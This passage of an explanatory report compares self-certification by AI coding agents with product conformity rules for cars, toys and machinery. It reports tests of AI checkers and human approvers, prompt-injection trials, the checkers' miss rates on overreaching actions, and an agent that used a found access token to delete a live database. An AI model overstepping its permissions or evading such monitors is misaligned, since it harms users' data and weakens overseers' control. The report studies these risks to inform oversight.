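People may therefore be a better complement to a model than another model is. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on a set of bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before the code was released. Claude Opus 5 identified 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed. Adding its review to theirs would have raised the share caught from 50% to about 82%. The benchmark fixed the human figure at 50%, so it doesn't show that the model reviews better than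 people do. The AI reviewers did much worse on a company's internal code, where finding a bug more often required specialist knowledge or running the program.

### A verdict without outside evidence

Claude Opus 5 could list up to five suspected bugs for each change, but an agent that certifies its own work has to decide whether the work is correct, which is harder. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished code was correct. The models were not told who had written the code, which removed one source of bias, but they were still right only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

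In the main experiment, ten agents worked through 280 chains of 20 software requests, with each request building on the code from the previous ones. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. On average, the agents completed 95% of the requests when they handled them separately, but only 51% of the chains. After an agent submitted a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and the agents seldom found the mistake later.

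Cuadron and Gupta then added a check based on hidden tests from the projects' human developers. After a failed request, the agent learned only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with this message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test, by three to nine percentage points. An outside check therefore has to retest the whole program after each repair, not just the fault that prompted it.

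## Records of AI agents and driverless cars in use

Records of agents in use cover far more work than an experiment can, and the people in them are doing their own work, with something to lose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including a sample of 500,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it runs on.

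### How often the agent asks and how often people interrupt

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

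Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Counting the stops can't show whether it is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns, 100 of which would go wrong, and asks a question on 100 turns. It would ask on about ten of the turns that would go wrong if it chose at random, and on all 100 if it could identify them perfectly, but the record would show a 10% rate of asking in both cases.

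Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which is some evidence that it can distinguish between tasks, but doesn't show that it recognises the right moments to ask within a task. Similarly, Hathidara's trained agents got better at recognising tasks they would fail, but couldn't reliably recognise which attempt at a task was failing. The study has no data on what Claude Code would have done if it hadn't asked, or on whether the turns on which it didn't ask went well, so the study can't show whether Claude Code stops at the right moments. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they relied on Claude to classify them.

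People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed.

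That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some users also stop approving actions without starting to monitor the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

The study also covers about a million tool calls by agents that other organisations built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of those calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so agents had less supervision on tasks with more room for error. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

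### How well people review what an agent asks

Escalation helps only if the person asked makes a good decision. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly push back on some requests.

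Experiments in which the researchers know which actions are harmful give a better measure. For Anthropic's study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

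In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The faulty code passed the checks supplied with the task, so the programmers had to find the fault by reading the code or testing it themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

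| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden faults in code | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | Seven actions beyond the request | 60% |
| Yan | 44 people who saw only what a model passed on | The same seven actions | 54% |
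| Yan | 35 people who set rules in advance | The same seven actions | 40% |

The testers may have scored so low partly because they had no project of their own at risk. They also caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Yan's participants may have done better because they had at most 18 decisions to make, each described in plain language.

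In Yan's second group, escalating the right actions to a person did not always stop them. The model let eight harmless actions through and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the request, but people still approved the overreaching ones 46% of the time. These approvals were not all necessarily mistakes, since the action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. The third group could have banned whole categories of action in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

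Reviewers also had little idea when they had missed something. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault. Those who found it had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it. A person's confidence in an approval is therefore no more reliable than an agent's.

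Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully may still approve some of its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the actions that still needed approval.

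*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Poor review lowers the 0.95 threshold from the earlier example, in which a review cost 5 and an error cost 100. If the reviewer catches only a share r of errors and never blocks a good action, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is below

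1 − 5/(100 × r)

The threshold for acting alone falls to about 0.92 if the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and to 0.63 if the reviewer catches 13.6%. An agent below 0.95 can therefore be right to act alone simply because nobody reviews its requests properly. Its errors are just as harmful, so it is better to improve the review than to lower the threshold.

### Replacing the person with a second model

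In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model handles most approvals. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, 2026. Actions such as reading files go ahead without a check, but the second model decides whether to allow riskier ones, such as running commands or contacting outside services.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent might otherwise persuade the checker that an unsafe action was safe. The checker is also a separate model call, which should reduce the leniency models show towards their own actions.

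Auto mode therefore doesn't use the agent's self-estimate in its decisions, though the agent can still choose to ask a question. Anthropic, the company that built the agent, now certifies the agent's actions in its place, because it trains both models and writes the default rules. Claude Code returns to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

The checker makes a quick first pass that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. In March 2026, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee authorised. The second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

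With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

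The August 2026 study gave the checker the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers. The checker blocked 937 of them (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the checker missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. This is strong evidence against routinely asking people to approve every command, but the commands were clearly dangerous, and the published comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands each side would have blocked.

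Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages don't give the risk per session. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of the difference could come from auto mode itself, but without random assignment nobody can say how much.

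Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests and has a commercial stake in the results. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Outside firms did some of the work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker with synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic never saw. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the checker.

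Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in external content could take over an agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when the latest models ran without permission checks, so most of the protection came from the models rather than auto mode.

Auto mode did much worse in a test that Anthropic didn't run. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that were deliberately ambiguous about how far the agent could go, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. This is compatible with the 17% because the researchers chose difficult cases, while Anthropic's came from ordinary work. A single miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how the checker will perform on a different mix of tasks. Anthropic has also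 changed the checker since that test.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes customers who do this. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure, and one at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. Both engineers reserve manual review for actions that are hard to undo, so they have fewer prompts to review.

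OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox with limited access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews its requests to go outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives Codex's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. This is more information than Anthropic's reviewer gets. It may help the reviewer understand unusual cases, but it also exposes the reviewer to Codex's own account of what it is doing.

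*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

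The reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions in OpenAI's tests. Those tests used artificial cases, so the result can't show that the reviewer is better than Anthropic's checker. For acceptable actions, OpenAI used ones that users had already approved, and the reviewer agreed with about 99% of those approvals. But if people approve most prompts out of habit, this is weak evidence that the approvals were right. Trębacz and colleagues say the system doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

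### Permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer public record, and they need official permission for each increase in autonomy. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but California also requires permits before a company can test a self-driving car on public roads or offer it to the public. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars.

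Much of the evidence still comes from the company. The regulation itself, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires a company seeking deployment to:

- certify that it has completed the test miles across the conditions in which the cars will operate
- certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside those conditions
- describe its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the cars are safe
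- report collisions, hard braking and cases where a driverless car became stuck
- show that it can pay for injuries and damage, through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

The DMV can demand more information and consult outside experts about the safety case. A company that wants to change the approved operating conditions needs an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 more test miles.

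The mileage requirement can reveal obvious faults, but it can't establish that a car is safer than a human driver. By the earlier rule for faultless cases, 50,000 miles without a failure gives 95% confidence only that the car fails less often than about once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers go much further than that between injury crashes. The decision therefore depends heavily on the safety case, which the company writes.

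Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also decides for itself whether its cars are ready before it seeks or uses a permission. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a review that combines the results of all the company's safety methods with engineering judgement about a particular set of operating conditions. Waymo approves deployment when it concludes that the cars pose no unreasonable risk under those conditions. The company therefore certifies its own product, although the car doesn't rate its own readiness.

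### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company, had permits for both driverless testing and deployment when one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car had hit her first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, when staying still would have been safer. In its recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over in some circumstances.

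The DMV suspended both permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the suspension order, officials learned about the attempt to pull over from another government agency, not from Cruise. The company disputed this, saying it had shown officials the full video. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence an investigation.

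The car's error and the company's incomplete account were independent failures, so a more accurate car would not have made the company more candid. The DMV discovered the omission because it had a source of information other than Cruise, which more data from Cruise could not have replaced.

### Waymo's freeway restriction and its crash record

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 11, the DMV barred the company from California's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo cars had been involved in repeated incidents in construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding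 back traffic. The ban covers deployment and driverless testing, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Potter notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. Its cars kept running on city streets.

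Over the same period, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, by the company's own analysis. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports this figure, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Collision reports also go to federal regulators, so outsiders can check part of the analysis. This is much stronger evidence than 50,000 test miles, and stronger than anything available for coding agents, whose failures have no comparable reporting system.

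The crash record and the restriction are consistent. Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its injury figures. A car can enter many closed work zones before it hits a worker, just as an agent can run many unauthorised commands before one deletes something important. The 82% is also an average over all of Waymo's driving, so a serious weakness in one uncommon situation would barely change it. Because Waymo updates its software, the miles come from a series of systems, not just the latest one.

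Regulators can partly fill this gap by recording dangerous behaviour before it causes an injury. California's rules require reports of hard braking and system failures as well as crashes. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. Officers can issue these notices even if the car doesn't detect the violation or the company doesn't report it, but the notices cover only violations that officers see.

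## Which goods the law lets makers certify themselves

California makes driverless car companies apply for permits, but most goods go on sale without any official having examined them. The European Union's template for product rules is *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). It sets out procedures, called modules, for conformity assessment, or showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Lawmakers choose from these modules when they write rules for a particular kind of product. The European Commission (2026) is revising the framework and planned to propose changes in the third quarter of 2026, but the Decision is still in force.

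### How a maker certifies its own product

In Module A, the lightest procedure, the maker does everything itself. A company that makes desk lamps, for example, would:

1. work out which legal requirements apply and analyse the risks, such as electric shock and fire
2. compile a technical file with a description of the lamp, drawings, calculations, test reports and a list of the standards it followed
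3. control production so that every lamp matches the file
4. sign a declaration of conformity for the model, which makes the company responsible for its compliance
5. put the CE mark on each lamp
6. keep the file and the declaration for ten years, so that the authorities can inspect them.

The CE mark is therefore the maker's own statement that the product meets the EU rules that require the mark. No authority has to see the file before the lamp goes on sale. The Decision relies on the maker because the maker knows the design and production process in detail.

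The maker's duties continue after the sale. A maker that has reason to believe its product doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities immediately if the product is dangerous. If the risks justify it, the maker must also test samples of products already on the market and keep a register of complaints.

### When an outsider has to be involved

Other modules require a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU state to carry out third-party assessments. In Module B, the notified body examines the design, usually along with a specimen, and issues a certificate if the design complies. Under Module C, the maker then declares that its production matches the certified design. The maker must report any later change that might affect compliance and get additional approval for it. In Module G, the notified body examines each unit, and in Module H, it approves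 and monitors the maker's quality system. In every case the maker still signs the declaration, so a certificate doesn't replace the maker's own responsibility.

Under Modules A1 and A2, the maker declares conformity itself, but either a notified body or an accredited in-house body tests or spot-checks the products. According to a European Commission paper on conformity assessment, an in-house body may do only conformity assessment and must be independent of the company's commercial, design and production units. This is a useful standard for AI companies that use one of their models to check another. A checker like the one in Claude Code's auto mode would meet it only if the people responsible for the checker had no part in building or selling the agent.

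Under Article 4 of the Decision, lawmakers have to consider whether a module suits the type of product and matches the nature and degree of the risk. They should avoid modules that are too burdensome for that risk. Where they make third-party assessment compulsory, they should consider makers' need to choose between product certification and quality-system approval. The Commission's paper adds that a maker's own statement may be enough for products of low risk and complexity. These criteria are broad, but lawmakers apply them, and a maker can choose only among the modules the law offers for its product.

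### How standards open the self-certification route for toys

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A toymaker can use Module A if it has followed such standards and they cover all the safety requirements for its toy. Otherwise, a notified body has to examine the design.

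A company that makes stuffed bears can test their seams, small parts and flammability against published standards and then sign the declaration itself. If it adds a heating element that no standard covers, it needs a notified body.

The EU's 2025 toy regulation keeps this arrangement. It entered into force on January 1, 2026, but will mostly apply from August 1, 2030 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Until then, toymakers follow the 2009 directive, and Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)* notes that stock that complies with the directive can stay on the market afterwards. CECheck's compliance guide, *Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, describes Module A as the route for the great majority of toys under the new rules too. The main paperwork change is that a digital product passport replaces the paper declaration, as Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product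 passport* explains.

Following a standard still leaves much to the maker's judgement. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, defends Module A as a legitimate procedure, but points out that makers remain responsible for assessing all of a product's risks and deciding which standards are suitable. A standard does make the declaration easier to check, because an inspector can repeat the same test and compare the results.

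### Machinery that relies on self-evolving software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, bases the choice of procedure on the risk and the standards. It applies from January 20, 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, and divides machinery into three groups.

| Group | Can the maker certify it alone? |
|---|---|
| Machinery outside the list in Annex I, such as most packaging machines | Yes, with Module A |
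| Annex I, Part B, such as circular saws | Yes, if it follows standards or official specifications for that category that cover all the relevant requirements |
| Annex I, Part A, such as vehicle lifts | No. A notified body has to examine the design, examine each unit or approve the quality system |

According to a summary by the European Parliament, Part A has six categories, two of which concern software. One covers safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure safety functions. The other covers machinery with such systems built in.

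Suppose a warehouse robot uses machine learning to detect people and stop its arm before it hits them. If the software counts as self-evolving, the maker needs a notified body to assess it. Software that only chooses which parcel to pick up doesn't perform a safety function, so it isn't in either category. An AI agent could therefore control much of what a machine does without the maker needing a notified body.

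The regulation also sets out when a category belongs in Part A. It must present a serious risk, which depends partly on whether the harm is reversible, and at least one of these conditions must hold:

- no standards or official specifications cover the relevant safety requirements
- similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that the design leaves in place
- makers keep misapplying the standards, and inspections haven't led to much improvement
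- methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain.

The last condition fits machine learning well. While preparing the reform, the European Commission questioned whether makers could fully assess the risks of machine-learning applications before sale. It was also concerned about software updates that change a machine's behaviour after it is sold.

The European Commission originally proposed to include all software that ensures safety functions, "including AI systems". The final wording is narrower and less clear. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance site, points out that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also systems that learned during training and then stayed fixed. On the first reading, an agent whose model doesn't change after release would be exempt, however unpredictable its behaviour.

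The amendments of July 2026 kept the requirement for third-party assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's main requirements apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. The amendments didn't change the list in Annex I or the assessment routes. Makers can use AI Act standards to show that they meet the new requirements until machinery standards exist, but a Part A product needs a notified body even if it follows every standard.

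### What the AI Act leaves to the provider

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, and others because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and grading exams. Ordinary coding isn't on the list, so the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would not have needed a conformity assessment even in Europe.

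Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers (the companies that market AI systems under their own names) assess most Annex III systems themselves, through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the system's development and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants can do this even if no harmonised standard exists.

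The rule for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, is more like the one for toys. The provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official specifications. Otherwise it must involve a notified body.

It is odd that a toymaker must go to a notified body when there is no standard, but the provider of a hiring agent need not. According to its recitals, the Act limits third-party assessment at first because existing certifiers have experience of product safety, and these systems pose different risks. That concern is reasonable, because an examiner without good tests may issue a reassuring certificate based on little evidence. But the provider doesn't have good tests either, and it has more to gain from a favourable result.

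### A provider's finding that its system is not high-risk

A provider may also decide that its system isn't high-risk even though Annex III lists its use. Article 6 allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. An agent that files job applications by date might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

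This decision matters more than internal control, because a provider that exempts its system doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. It must still document its assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and give the authorities the assessment on request. The 2026 amendments shortened the database entry and removed the summary of the provider's reasons, so the public can still see which exemption the provider relies on but not why it believes the exemption applies. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on classifying systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

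Like the provider, an agent at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale decides whether a check applies to it whenever it judges that an action isn't consequential enough to need approval. But the provider has to put its reasons in writing, and it can be fined for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules.

### Changes to a system after its assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't require one.

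This rule could accommodate an agent whose threshold for acting alone moves with its recent results, as in Assuncao's design. The provider could assess the agent at thresholds from 0.90 to 0.98 and document that range. The threshold could then move within the range without a new assessment, but a threshold of 0.80 would fall outside what the provider had assessed. Replacing the underlying model is a harder case because it might change the agent's behaviour on every task without changing its stated purpose. The provider would need new test results to know whether the system still complied.

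### The 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU says it postponed them partly because standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

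The amendments also clarify the rules for regulated products, such as toys or lifts, that contain high-risk AI. If a product's own rules let the maker certify it by following standards, the maker can still do so, but only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, this option is unavailable.

The European Union has also given new powers to the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Claude Code fits this description, but Cursor's agent running on an Anthropic model doesn't. If such a system is high-risk and needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, and a notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays, but the Commission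 assigns the work, whereas under Module B the maker chooses its own examiner.

"Agentic AI" now appears in the list of technologies that notified bodies use to state what they are competent to assess. The listing prepares for third-party assessment of agents but does not require it.

Providers that break the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If the chance of detection is 2%, as in the earlier example of a skipped safety test, the expected fine is at most €6 million. A provider of that size could easily gain more by releasing a product a few months early.

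### Cars and children's products in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The maker attaches a label stating that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and no agency approves the design beforehand. The maker may not attach the label if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the statement is false. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some new vehicles and investigates possible defects. If a vehicle fails a standard or has a safety defect, the maker must notify owners and provide a free remedy.

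The duty to recall extends to defects that no standard covers, which makes it useful for new technology. Cruise's 2023 recall concerned how its software reacted after a collision, which no federal standard addressed. A system that relied only on declared compliance with standards would not have covered that fault.

The United States decided that the maker's own testing wasn't enough for children's products. In 2007, companies including Mattel recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. If a children's safety rule applies to a product for children aged 12 or under, the product must pass tests at a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. The maker or importer still issues the certificate, but has to base it on the laboratory's results. A company can rely on its own testing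 for a general-use product under a safety rule, such as an adult's bicycle helmet.

The maker has to repeat the tests after a material change to the product and at regular intervals, normally at least once a year. An in-house laboratory can qualify only if the Commission finds that the company can't unduly influence the results.

Lead in paint was already illegal and easy for a laboratory to measure, but Congress acted because makers had failed to control their suppliers and because parents can't see lead, which can permanently harm a child. The EU's machinery rules allow the same response, because makers that keep misapplying standards for a category of machine can lose the right to certify it themselves. But Europe also had the 2007 recalls and still lets toymakers certify their own toys if they follow standards. Regulators with similar evidence can reach different conclusions about how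 far to trust a maker's declaration.

### Applying the conditions to an agent

All these laws require someone to answer for the declaration. Under EU product law, a manufacturer is a natural or legal person, so a company can sign a declaration but an agent can't. An agent also has no money to pay a fine. When several companies contribute to a product, the one that markets it under its own name is usually responsible. If Cursor's agent were a high-risk system, Cursor would be the provider, and the AI Act would require a written agreement with Anthropic about the information and technical access Cursor needed to comply. The agent's self-estimates could still be part of the evidence, much as a thermometer reading can be part of a lamp's technical file, but someone else would have to show that the estimates were accurate.

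The argument that the maker knows its product best is weaker for agents. A lamp maker can calculate how hot the casing will get and explain the result from its drawings. An AI company knows how it trained a model and how the model performed in tests, but it can't derive the agent's next action from the design. The agent knows more about the case in front of it, but in most experiments agents have judged their own chances of success poorly. Neither the company nor the agent has the combination of knowledge that the Decision attributes to a manufacturer.

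A declaration also assumes that the product stays the same. A lamp maker's declaration covers a lamp design, and production controls keep each lamp like the ones that passed the tests. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions, any of which can change in use. At PocketOS, the agent gained the power to delete live data when it found an access token, although nobody had altered the software. A company could address part of this problem by declaring conformity only for a fixed version, tools and permissions, and by enforcing those limits with controls outside the agent.

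Someone would still need to be responsible for changes made by customers. Under the machinery rules, a business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, which is a workable approach. A similar rule for agents would require a business to reassess an agent before connecting it to a live database. That might be a heavy burden for a company as small as PocketOS, but the developer can't test the agent against a database it has never seen.

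The rules for toys and for Part B machinery also require a public standard. An agent that reports a 95% chance of success is forecasting the result of one action, not showing that it meets a requirement. A standard for self-estimates might specify a minimum AUROC, a maximum failure rate among actions above the threshold, and test tasks that the developer hasn't seen. Inspectors could then repeat the measurement. Without such a standard, a company's declaration that its agent "knows when to ask" has no agreed meaning, and under the toy rules the product would go to a notified body.

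Self-declaration is easiest to justify when the risk is low, but an agent's risk varies with each action. The same coding agent can label a bug report or delete a storage volume. Lawmakers decide in advance which procedure applies to a lamp or a lift. The equivalent for an agent is to sort its actions in advance, as Waghmare and Sufi do, in a list that the agent can't change.

Agents can meet the record-keeping condition more easily than most products can. A log can show every command an agent ran, its estimate beforehand and the result, whereas a lamp leaves no record of how its owner used it. The company has to store the log where the agent can't access it and keep it long enough for an inspector to examine it.

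Correcting a fault after release is also easier for some agents than for cars. A company that hosts its agent can withdraw a faulty version from all its customers at once, while a carmaker has to find the owners and often repair each car. A model with downloadable weights is much harder to recall, because copies remain on computers that the developer doesn't control. Even a perfect recall doesn't undo earlier failures, such as deleted data, and it can't begin until someone notices the fault and reports it.

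## How often self-declared goods fail inspection

When a manufacturer certifies its own product, public authorities can check its declaration only after the product goes on sale. The EU calls these checks market surveillance, and Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 governs them for most non-food goods. The results give some idea of how far to trust manufacturers' declarations.

### How market surveillance works

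Each EU country has its own market surveillance authorities. Inspectors can demand a product's declaration and technical file, enter a company's premises without notice, buy samples under a false name and send them to a laboratory. If a product fails, the authority normally tells the business to correct the fault. If the business doesn't, the authority can ban sales, order shops to withdraw the product or order a recall from customers. Authorities warn each other about dangerous products through an alert system called Safety Gate.

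For toys, electrical goods and many other products, a maker outside the EU needs a business or representative inside it that keeps the declaration and answers to the authorities. Customs officers can hold a suspicious shipment, but they normally release it unless the surveillance authority asks them within four working days to keep it.

These checks reach very few products. France's consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, took 2,958 non-food products for safety analysis in 2025, including 820 it bought online, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*. World Footwear's *Coalition urges EU to strengthen marketplace accountability* (2026) reports that about 5.9 billion low-value parcels entered the EU that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since France is one of 27 countries and thousands of parcels may contain the same product. But even a million parcel checks a year across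 the EU would reach about one parcel in 5,900.

Laboratory tests are also expensive. The UK's product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), had to buy about 2,400 items to test 750 models, because many tests needed several units of the same model. OPSS's *Product Safety* (2023) warns that repeating the exercise would take considerable resources.

### What the main surveys found

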